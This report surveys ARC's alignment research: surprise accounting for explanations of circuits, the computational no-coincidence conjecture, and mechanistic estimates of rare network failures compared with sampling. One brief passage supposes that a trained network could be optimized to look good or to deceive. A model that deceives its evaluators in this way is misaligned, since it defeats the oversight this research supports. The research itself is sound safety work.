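With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each carries one bit of surprise. A brute-force proof would have to check 256 cases.

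The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so noticing that it is an OR adds one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one input of each pair has a NOT gate, so the two always carry opposite values. In later layers, either both have a NOT gate or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the two inputs to the final OR, so this observation adds 15 bits of surprise.

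The opposition between the halves helps only if it lasts until the final gate. At this stage the explanation still treats all the other gates as equally likely to be AND or OR. When two corresponding gates have opposite inputs and one is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are always opposite too. If both are ANDs, they are never TRUE together, and if both are ORs, they are TRUE together half the time. These last two cases average to one quarter, the same as for unrelated outputs. Only the AND/OR pairs, which are half of the cases, preserve the opposition, so the correlation weakens from −1 to −0.5. It halves again in each of the next two layers, to −0.125 at the final gate.

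An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which has a probability of 0.25 if the inputs are unrelated. A correlation of −0.125 lowers that probability by an eighth, to 0.21875, and raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits. Including the pattern adds 15 bits and removes about 15.08, so the total hardly changes.

The last observation is that the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. Describing this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates, and it means that corresponding gates have opposite values in every layer. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half computes the negation of the top. The OR of a statement and its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

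The pattern of NOT gates barely reduced the total surprise until it was combined with the other pattern. A search that accepted only steps with a clear immediate gain could have stopped at 107 bits. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, which improves a score in many small steps, so this could become a practical difficulty.

### When to stop looking

Jacob Hilton, the ARC researcher who wrote the example, knew that the circuit had no further structure because he had built it. He chose the gates of the top half at random, made a negated copy of that half, and joined the two halves with an OR. This construction forces the relationships counted in the 23 bits, and everything else about the circuit is random.

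ARC's general test compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior, both measured in bits. For example, someone who generates random circuits until one has a property of probability 1 in 2ᵏ will need about 2ᵏ attempts, so k bits of selection can account for k bits of surprise. If the total surprise is much higher than the optimization, some coincidence remains unexplained, and there is probably more structure to find. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

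It is hard to know how much optimization went into a trained network. The number of bits needed to store the weights gives an upper limit. For a trillion 16-bit weights, that limit is 16 trillion bits, but the true figure could be far lower.

The same test determines when a lookup table, a plain list of inputs and outputs, is a good enough explanation. A table of the circuit's 256 outputs takes 256 bits and leaves no surprise, so its total is the same as with no explanation at all. The table is a poor explanation because one with 23 bits exists. But suppose a network has memorized a thousand yes-or-no facts. A table of them takes a thousand bits. If the facts are unrelated, no shorter explanation exists, so the table is as good as any explanation can be. If the network had learned a rule that generated the facts, an explanation that used the rule could have a lower total.

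A good explanation also does not have to be a proof, although the 23-bit explanation is one. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

### What should a gate cost?

The OR gate adds one bit of surprise because Hilton considers only AND and OR gates and treats them as equally likely. In effect, he compares the circuit with a reference class, a collection of circuits from which it might have come. In his class, a coin toss decides whether each gate is AND or OR, and a separate toss for each gate input decides whether it has a NOT.

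Choosing a different class changes the bit counts. Suppose a gate could also be an XOR, which outputs TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE, and all three types were equally likely. Specifying a gate's type would then take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the total for the full explanation would rise from 23 to about 27.7. One could also argue that the explanation has to specify which gate is the OR, adding almost four bits in a circuit with 15 gates.

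The choice of reference class can reverse the ranking of two explanations. If three in ten gate inputs in the reference class had a NOT, instead of half, specifying the pattern of NOT gates would add about 15.5 bits of surprise and still remove only about 15.1, so including it would make the explanation worse. The drop to 23 bits would remain large under changes of this size, but small differences between explanations are weak evidence of which is better.

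Hilton has conceded that his choice is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. The 2024 paper on unpredictable errors explored related questions but did not remove the obstacle. Christiano and colleagues compare their estimator's best guess with a guess about a coin whose bias somebody chose by an unknown procedure. An observer can still give a probability of heads, but it depends on the observer's prior beliefs about how coins get their biases. Similarly, two people with different beliefs about where a circuit came from will assign different amounts of surprise to its gates.

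The problem is worse for a trained network, because training has made its weights untypical of an obvious reference class, random weights. Hilton wants to allow explanations that combine several classes, and perhaps some that use "subjective" classes without precise probabilities. In an overview of its work up to 2024, ARC called surprise accounting an informal framework with "many missing details". One such detail is how many outputs to count. Hilton could add up the surprise over all 256 of the circuit's inputs, but a network that takes real numbers has no finite list of inputs.

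### How it differs from description length

Statisticians have used similar two-part scores for decades. The minimum description length principle favors the model that gives the shortest total description of a dataset, counting the bits for the model and the bits for the data given the model. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges a model for its number of parameters k and for how badly it fits n data points. In bits, and up to a constant factor, it is

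(k/2) × log₂ n + log₂(1/L),

where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. ARC notes that total surprise divides up in much the same way.

Hilton responds that surprise accounting uses the same idea as minimum description length for a different purpose. Minimum description length selects a model for data, whereas surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of an object that is already given. If the data were the circuit's 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. That circuit fits the data perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit outputs TRUE for every input.

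The two approaches are more similar if the object described is the circuit itself. It has 15 gates and 30 places where a NOT gate could go, so describing an arbitrary circuit of this shape takes 45 bits. If we already know that the bottom half negates the top and that the final gate is an OR, the description takes only 22 bits. This saves 23 bits, which equals the total surprise of the full explanation.

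A researcher at the Alignment Research Center builds on this connection in the 2026 overview, stating that any strange property of a network implies a lower Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the network's weights. Kolmogorov complexity alone does not measure structure, because a random string has a very high Kolmogorov complexity and no structure. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the part of the description that picks out a set in which the object is typical, and treats the rest as random.

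On this view, explaining a network would include describing a distribution from which its weights could be a typical sample. The explanation would then have to supply the reference class, which Hilton had to assume, and describing it would add to the total surprise. This is a promising way to avoid the arbitrary surprise values, but the researcher calls the thinking half-baked.

### Why a low total is no guarantee

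In the circuit example, brute force has already established the fact to be explained. In practice, the claim of interest, such as "this network never does X", is still in doubt. Hilton suggests starting with a weaker claim that sampling can support, such as "this network does X on less than one input in a million". The next step would be to look for the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise, and then use it to estimate how often the network does X.

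This works well for the circuit. Suppose testers knew only that it outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, which allows two exceptions. That claim carries about 241 bits of surprise with no explanation and about 95 with an explanation that points out the OR gate. The 23-bit explanation is still the best in the table. It rules out any exceptions, but only because it is a proof.

Most explanations of networks will not be proofs, and allowing for an exception adds few bits. If a similar circuit gave FALSE for one input, naming that input would add eight bits to the explanation, since there are 2⁸ inputs. The total would be about 31 bits, still far below 107. If the claim to be explained is an average, such as a network's accuracy, a sufficiently rare failure barely affects it, so leaving the failure out of the explanation adds almost no surprise.

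ARC's *AlgZoo*, which introduces a collection of very small trained networks, includes an example with both a low total surprise and a known error rate. The network has ten weights, and its task is to identify the smaller of two numbers. The researchers checked the signs of the weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, which added 14 bits. Four comparisons between coefficients added 4 more. They also checked that two pairs of coefficients were equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, which added 11 bits per pair. The total is around 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. The researchers think this plausibly matches the optimization that produced the network, and they are fairly comfortable calling the explanation a full understanding. The network still gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong, but the explanation succeeds as an estimate because it predicts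 that rate accurately.

The score also gives no extra weight to dangerous behavior, so an explanation can have a low total by accounting for what a network usually does. Hilton has suggested first finding a general explanation, then adjusting it with an objective that focuses on the rare cases of interest. ARC has considered objectives other than total surprise for this purpose.

### Why ARC now measures squared error

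ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but it now judges an estimate mainly by its squared error for a given amount of computation. An estimate from the weights has to be at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. If testers run a network n times and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by n. For a network that fails on 5% of inputs, 10,000 runs give an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95/10,000, or a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

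The change came in 2025 with the matching sampling principle. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when its methods were good enough. Squared error provides one that researchers can check by experiment or proof, without first agreeing on how much surprise to count for a gate. It is also closer to the intended use, since a developer needs an accurate estimate of how often a network will cause a catastrophe. ARC generally considers matching sampling challenging, but easier than full understanding. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano also judges estimates by the computation they need. He describes ARC's "bold conjecture" that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method.

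Squared error still leaves some choices arbitrary. An estimate for a single network could be accurate by luck, so ARC averages the error over many networks. These might come from different training runs or be copies of one network with random noise added to the weights. Somebody has to choose the collection, but the choice is explicit and others can repeat the test. An explanation could also score well just by containing the answer. Surprise accounting counts the bits used to store the answer, but squared error does not, so ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

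Low squared error can be too weak a standard for estimating rare failures. Suppose a network fails once in a billion inputs. With 10,000 runs, the expected squared error of sampling is about 10⁻¹³. An estimator that always returns zero has a much lower squared error, 10⁻¹⁸, but gives no warning of the failure. Sampling has the lower error only above about a billion runs, by which point it would probably have found a failure anyway. ARC's conjecture covers every budget, so always returning zero would not satisfy it, but a test limited to feasible budgets could not show this.

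## Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation that can be found?

Surprise accounting can only reward an explanation if one exists. ARC assumes that one always does, and it takes this assumption from mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) uses what he calls the no-coincidence principle to explain much of why mathematicians are so confident of many things they can't prove. The principle is that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics happens for a reason.

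One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, less than a million millionth away from a whole number. Numbers built this way usually fall anywhere between two whole numbers, so this looks like an extraordinary coincidence. Number theorists can explain it by writing the number as 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms.

The principle requires a reason only for departures from the expected, so it also implies that a departure with no reason behind it does not happen. For example, mathematicians have computed 62.8 trillion digits of π without finding any bias, and nobody can imagine a reason for one to start later. If there is no such reason, the digits will remain unbiased. Gowers credits the mathematician Don Zagier with a related point, that many problems in number theory are hard because they ask for a proof that exactly the expected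 thing happens.

ARC's version is stronger because it adds that the reason, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement it explains. Matolcsi (2025), who worked on ARC's agenda until January 2025, calls this the agenda's cornerstone in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network would. If that success must have a reason about as long as the network, then ARC can hope to find it while the network trains.

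Gowers claims the principle only for natural statements, and considers a statement more natural the less it depends on arbitrary constants. A statement about a particular network depends on billions of them, in the form of its weights. A long enough search over that many constants could find a network that has a strange property only by luck. ARC's scoring allows for this by comparing surprise with the amount of optimization, but the examples from number theory don't show that the principle still holds for statements about particular networks.

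### A conjecture about circuits

This principle is too vague to argue about easily, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a precise version in its 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The precise version concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits using only gates that can be undone. No two inputs give the same output, so the circuit shuffles the possible strings. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

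A short count shows how strange this property is. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If the circuit shuffles strings more or less at random, each output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of hits is 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ, and the probability of no hits at all is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit. We expect 1,024 hits, and the probability of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, which is a surprise of almost 1,500 bits.

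Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that puts a NOT gate on every wire turns the final zeros into ones. For large n, a random generator would produce this circuit with probability far greater than e^(−2ⁿ), because its description is short. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structure that accounts for the property, and that a fairly short string can identify this structure.

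The conjecture says that there is a verifier V, a program that reads a circuit and an advice string π and either accepts or rejects. V has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. It must meet two conditions:

1. For every circuit with property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

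V resembles a proof checker, but it can accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Whether an input ending in n zeros gives a hit then depends only on its middle n bits. These bits have 2ⁿ possible values, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a hit, so the chance of no hits, and therefore of property P, is about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits have P for no further reason, and V has to accept them. For those circuits, π can contain no useful information except that the first n bits stay the same. This is also true of the 63% that lack P, so V would accept them too.

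This limits how useful the conjecture could be for worst-case claims. Property P is such a claim, since it covers 2²ⁿ inputs and a single exception makes it false. If V accepts, the circuit has a structure that makes P plausible, but P may still be false.

ARC reached this version after two failed attempts. The first was about explaining why a circuit with a single output always outputs 1, like Hilton's circuit that always outputs TRUE. But many random circuits of that type give the same output for every input, so the behavior isn't surprising. V could also ignore π and run the circuit on a few random inputs. The second attempt was about explaining why a circuit with n outputs never outputs all zeros. This made sampling harder, but the behavior was still unsurprising for the same reason. Reversible circuits mix their inputs well, and hits are so rare that sampling is useless. For n = 100,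 V would need about 10³⁰ runs to expect a single hit in an ordinary circuit. ARC is open to changing the exact wording, and concedes that a clever sampling method might still make the conjecture true for an uninteresting reason.

### How strong is the conjecture?

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by whether an answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has such a certificate, and coNP is the class where every "no" does. The question "does this circuit have property P?" is in coNP, because one input that violates P proves that the answer is no. A "yes" has no obvious certificate, because it is a claim about so many inputs. The question is also as hard as any in coNP.

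If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, π would certify that a circuit has it, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Gowers calls that an extraordinary consequence, and few complexity theorists believe that NP = coNP. ARC's conjecture is weaker because V may be wrong about 1% of random circuits.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows how to make the 1% smaller with an extra assumption. When V wrongly accepts a circuit, the input that violates property P and the advice that led V to accept form a short certificate of the mistake. By a standard result about the hardest problems in NP, a fast procedure can therefore turn any circuit C into a second circuit that lacks P exactly when V wrongly accepts C. The improved verifier accepts C only if V accepts both circuits. If C has P, so does the second circuit, and V accepts both. If V wrongly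 accepts C, the second circuit lacks P, so V may still reject it.

The extra assumption is that each round catches at least a fixed share of the remaining mistakes. If the share were a tenth, 88 rounds would reduce the error from 1% to below one in a million. But the bound on V's running time grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. If the running time grew slowly enough, V could be made perfect, since there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, and the conjecture would then imply NP = coNP. One of the conjecture's proposers replied that an easy proof of this seems unlikely, and had no view on whether the extra assumption holds. The amplification post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

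The conjecture would be hard to prove or disprove. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, so disproving it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. (Here P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, not the property above.) If the conjecture is true, ARC suspects that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out every circuit that has the property by luck. ARC thinks a more realistic goal is to find a particular verifier that seems to work. Even that might be unsatisfying, because the conjecture does not require π to describe structure in any meaningful sense.

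### From circuits to neural networks

Reversible circuits don't look much like neural networks. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) examines when a very wide network with random weights scatters its outputs as thoroughly as a random circuit does. For this to happen, the activation function, which the network applies after each multiplication by its weights, must average to zero over a standard normal distribution.

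ReLU fails this test because it is never negative. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, one ReLU layer gives them a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and further layers push it towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore responds almost identically to all inputs. With tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric around zero, correlations shrink towards zero instead. ReLU also passes the test if one subtracts about 0.4 from its output.

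Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As written, this version seems to need a repair. Each output is all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of inputs that give one is 1, and about 37% of random networks would have the property by chance. No verifier can accept all of these networks and still reject 99% of random networks. Using only half of the output numbers would fix this, because the expected number of inputs that make them all negative would rise to 2^(n/2).

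The theory also has a gap, because the count treats the outputs for exponentially many inputs as independent. The remaining dependence is exponentially small for reversible circuits, but Dunbar and Aaronson could only show that it is polynomially small for networks of practical width. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. The conjecture is also about random networks, whereas ARC ultimately wants to explain trained ones.

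### The Hadamard conjecture

The best evidence for the principle is its record in mathematics. Matolcsi reports that he and his colleagues at ARC looked at many famous theorems and conjectures, and could almost always find a heuristic explanation about as simple as the statement. He is unsure whether this holds for the solution of the Basel problem, which says that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, or for Jacobi's formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares. The Hadamard conjecture worries him more, because they found no simple argument for it.

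A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the places. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the number of rows has to be a multiple of 4. The Hadamard conjecture is that a matrix exists for every multiple of 4, and mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it.

The presumption of independence suggests that there is no Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. Such a matrix has 222,778 pairs of rows, and the two rows in each pair must agree in exactly half of their places. Two random rows do so about 3% of the time. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size would be about 2⁻⁶⁷²⁰⁰⁰. Correcting for odd and even numbers, as in the twin prime estimate, still leaves the expected number far below one. So if Hadamard matrices exist at every multiple of 4, that is an outrageous coincidence by the naive count, and there should be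 a reason for it.

Hadamard matrices exist for many sizes. A simple construction doubles the size of any Hadamard matrix, which covers all the powers of 2. Two others use a prime power q (a prime, or a prime multiplied by itself some number of times). One gives size q + 1 when q leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, and the other gives size 2(q + 1) when q leaves remainder 1. None of these constructions gives 668. The prime-power constructions would need q to be 667 = 23 × 29 or 333 = 9 × 37, neither of which is a prime power, and doubling would need a matrix of size 334, which is not a multiple of 4.

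Other methods filled most of the gaps. According to *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture*, the only sizes up to 1,208 still unsolved were 668, 716, 892 and 1,132. The number theorist Levent Alpöge then announced a matrix of size 668 on 12 August 2026 (Cook, 2026, *Constructing Hadamard matrices*). *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with two collaborators and Anthropic's model Claude to find matrices that fill every gap up to 2,000.

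These matrices make the conjecture somewhat more believable, since any counterexample now has to be larger than 2,000. Anyone can check a matrix by comparing its rows, but this doesn't explain why the next multiple of 4 should work. Matolcsi writes that ARC is more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed, and he finds this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda. The conjecture could also be true for a very long reason, which would be consistent with Gowers's principle but not with ARC's claim about length.

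### What a very long proof shows

The Riemann hypothesis appears to be true for a very long reason. One form of the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to any point differs from its predicted value by little more than it would if the primes were placed at random. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came with a four-page note but no paper. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

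However, the length of a proof is a poor guide to the length of a heuristic reason. Mathematicians have short reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis even without a proof. The primes behave like a random set in every other way that people have tested, and computers have checked an enormous number of cases. The hypothesis is that certain numbers, the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line, and mathematicians have proved that at least 40% of them do. It would be odd for only some of such a natural set to lie on a line. In 2023, Gowers gave the hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. Unlike a proof, these reasons don't have to rule out every conceivable pattern in the primes that would make the hypothesis false.

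The 17 million lines are also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the code proves a more general result too. A much shorter account may be possible, since Alpöge describes moving from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together. But Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that, as of 25 November, nobody had written a complete account for human readers.

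The proof gives ARC's outlook limited support. Mathematicians saw no reason for the primes to depart from randomness, concluded that they probably didn't, and were right. But because the expected thing happened, this case doesn't test whether surprising things always have short reasons. The Hadamard conjecture tests that better. The heuristic argument also left real doubt. Andrew Odlyzko, who computed many of the zeros, would not have been especially surprised by a very large counterexample, because the zeta function settles into its long-run behavior so slowly. Someone who needs a worst-case claim about a network would probably want more than 90% confidence.

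The episode does show that computers can check arguments far too long for people to read. One independent program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). ARC's explanations would also be unreadable, but there is no equivalent of Lean to check them.

### Can the explanation be found?

Even if a short explanation always exists, it may be impossible to find. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he puts at less than 50-50, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. For a neural network, finding the phenomenon means training the network, so the second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training.

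*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), divided ARC's plan into three steps: formalizing heuristic arguments, finding explanations, and checking whether a given behavior happens because of a given explanation. The post gave reasons for optimism about the first and last steps, but it had no simple story for why finding explanations should be feasible, and it called that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

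Christiano's argument for the second bet comes from the history of mathematics. People have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behavior, so perhaps it could also find the explanations, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

The same history contains less encouraging cases. Anyone with a good calculator can discover that e^(π√163) is almost a whole number, but explaining it takes advanced number theory. The Hadamard conjecture goes back to work from 1893 and still had no simple explanation when Matolcsi wrote about it. These may be exceptions, and a theory that takes a lot of work to develop can make many other things easy to explain. But Christiano's bet is about how the effort of discovering a phenomenon and the effort of explaining it grow as phenomena become more complex, and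 a list of past successes gives little evidence about that.

Even if ARC's conjecture is true, so that a suitable π exists and V can check it quickly, π may be hard to find. Gowers illustrates the general point with a lost telephone, which is easy to recognize but may be hard to find. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. Someone who obfuscates a program could leave it with a short explanation that only they can find.

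ARC hopes to avoid the hardest form of this search by building the explanation during training and updating it as the network changes in small steps. This requires access to the whole training process. Matolcsi raises the case of a company that only wants to adapt a model it trained years earlier, and thinks ARC would accept that this could make the plan fail.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano described more precisely what ARC is looking for. A network with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation, also with roughly a trillion parameters, that would help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need up to n more bits of advice. The explanation would cover the structure the network has learned, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer. Facts about the outside world that the network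 learned from data need separate treatment.

For example, given explanations of two chess programs, ARC would want to predict how often one beats the other from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. If people wrote a program by hand, they would also have to write part of its explanation by hand, and ARC conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program.

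So far, the second bet has little direct support. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the small networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. He also thinks the bet is specific enough that, if it is wrong, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

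## Can an estimate from the weights match or beat sampling?

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate, given a suitable explanation, can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle and now tests its estimates against it. The estimates do much better than sampling for some random networks, but so far only for wide, fairly shallow ones.

### What the principle requires

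ARC states the principle for a network M_θ, where M is the architecture and θ is the weights. The network takes two random inputs, a context c and a remainder x. For each context, the quantity to estimate is the network's average output over x. For a network that classifies pictures of animals, c could determine the species in the picture and x could determine everything else.

According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has an explanation π, with a length of order |θ| (at most a constant multiple of the number of weights). For every error tolerance ε above zero, they meet three conditions:

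1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is the time of about 1/ε² forward passes. (A forward pass is one run of the network, so ε = 0.01 allows about 10,000 runs.)
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no higher than that of sampling with 1/ε² runs: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

π cannot simply state the answer, because the question depends on the context c. A 100-bit context allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for π to list their answers. A good π therefore has to contain more general information about the network.

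ARC's guarantee is an average over contexts, so it allows a large error for a particular c. ARC can't require accuracy for every c because some architectures can treat c as a computer program and run it on x. G would then have to estimate the average output of any program, and the advice π couldn't be tailored to that program because π is fixed before c is known.

The conjecture rests on the idea that any gap between a naive estimate and the truth comes either from structure, which the explanation π can describe, or from a limited amount of randomness, which G can check directly. Suppose a naive estimate for a circuit with 100 input bits is that it outputs 1 half of the time, but the true rate is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that several gates reuse the same input. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true one time in 8, but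 a method that ignores the repeated x₂ gives one in 16. An explanation can identify the repetition, and G can correct for it without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1 for no deeper reason. π then specifies which bits matter, and G gets the exact answer by trying all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512, it counts half of the others as giving 1, and its expected squared error is about a quarter of that of sampling with 512 runs. The advantage is modest because most of the work is checking cases that follow no pattern. This is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general, though it expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure.

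Under the basic principle, π only has to exist. In a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", an algorithm must also be able to find it. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights θ. The seed determines the starting weights and the choice of training data at each step. For every T, there must be an algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π in at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. The squared error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts. E can follow the training run and build up the explanation as the weights change. If E takes as long as T, the total computing time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The basic version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so that T can pick the worst possible weights and E the most helpful explanation. Neither version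 requires G to check that π is true, which matters if someone might supply a deliberately misleading π.

### What counts as mechanistic

The third condition has no formal definition. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. He illustrates it with a problem from number theory.

The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

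Suppose we compute λ for m = 10,000 numbers and the values add up to 200. A sampling estimator assumes that the other billion numbers behave like these 10,000, so it divides the sum by m and returns 200/10,000 = 0.02. The mechanistic estimator starts by treating each value as equally likely to be +1 or −1, which makes the estimated average zero. It also treats the values as unrelated, so computing one changes only the estimate for that number. It therefore divides the sum by 2³⁰ and returns about 0.0000002.

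The mechanistic estimate is much better here. The true sum has a magnitude of roughly √(2³⁰), or about 33,000, so the true average is within a few hundred-thousandths of zero. But the mechanistic estimate would be badly wrong if its assumptions were false. For example, if λ were always +1, the estimate would be 0.00001 after 10,000 checks, while sampling would give the correct answer, 1. Correcting the mechanistic estimate would require an explanation of why λ is always +1.

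Winer's estimator assumes that λ is +1 about half of the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Mathematicians proved the first assumption long ago. Winer describes the second as unproven and adds that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge has since proved with Claude. In fact, the hypothesis implies a somewhat weaker result, that the sum of λ up to N is not much larger than √N, as it would be for N coin tosses. This is enough to make the estimator accurate, because if the sum over all the numbers and the sum over the checked ones are both small, the sum over the unchecked ones must be small too. It does not by itself establish full independence, which would also require, for example, that λ(i) gives no information about λ(i + 1).

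Winer's rule allows the estimator to choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it infers nothing about the numbers it has not checked. Similarly, if two neurons in a network are correlated on a hundred inputs, a mechanistic method must not assume that they are correlated in general. Winer worries that training has optimized the network to look good, and possibly to deceive, so he wants to break it into simple pieces that cannot "conspire". He admits that his explanation does not fully convey the concept.

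### Random problems, which need no explanation

ARC's firmest results are about random problems. A random network contains no learned structure, so there is nothing to explain. In the terms of the principle, θ is empty, the random weights are the context c, and G receives no π. These results test whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling in that case, but they don't test explanations, which the rest of ARC's plan depends on. ARC compares the results to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would be to update an explanation as training changes the weights.

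The first problem ARC solved was to estimate the fraction of all points that lie in all k half-spaces defined by k random directions. A direction v in n-dimensional space defines the half-space of points x for which v · x is zero or more. The fraction is also the probability that k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are all active at once. The presumption of independence gives 2⁻ᵏ, but the true fraction depends on the angles between the directions. Two half-spaces share a quarter of all points if their directions are at right angles, and a third if they are 60 degrees apart.

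ARC's method takes the directions one at a time. It starts with the constant function 1, multiplies it by a function that is 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside, and replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree. It then repeats both steps on that polynomial with the next half-space, continuing through all k directions. The average of the final polynomial is easy to compute exactly. The polynomials can have any degree d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², so more computation allows a closer approximation. The obvious way to find the closest polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow to compete with sampling. ARC reduced this to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials.

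ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* uses the same alternation of exact steps and simplifications on other problems in which many random factors are multiplied together. One is random 3-SAT, where the task is to estimate how many true/false assignments satisfy all of k random clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₅ or x₈". Another is the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones. At each step, the method keeps the information most likely to affect the final average. This can be judged before the remaining factors are multiplied in, because their distribution is known.

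For half-spaces and 3-SAT, ARC's method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. It is further behind for permanents. The method also depends on the random factors being very symmetric. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions are drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Cumulant propagation in a wide random network

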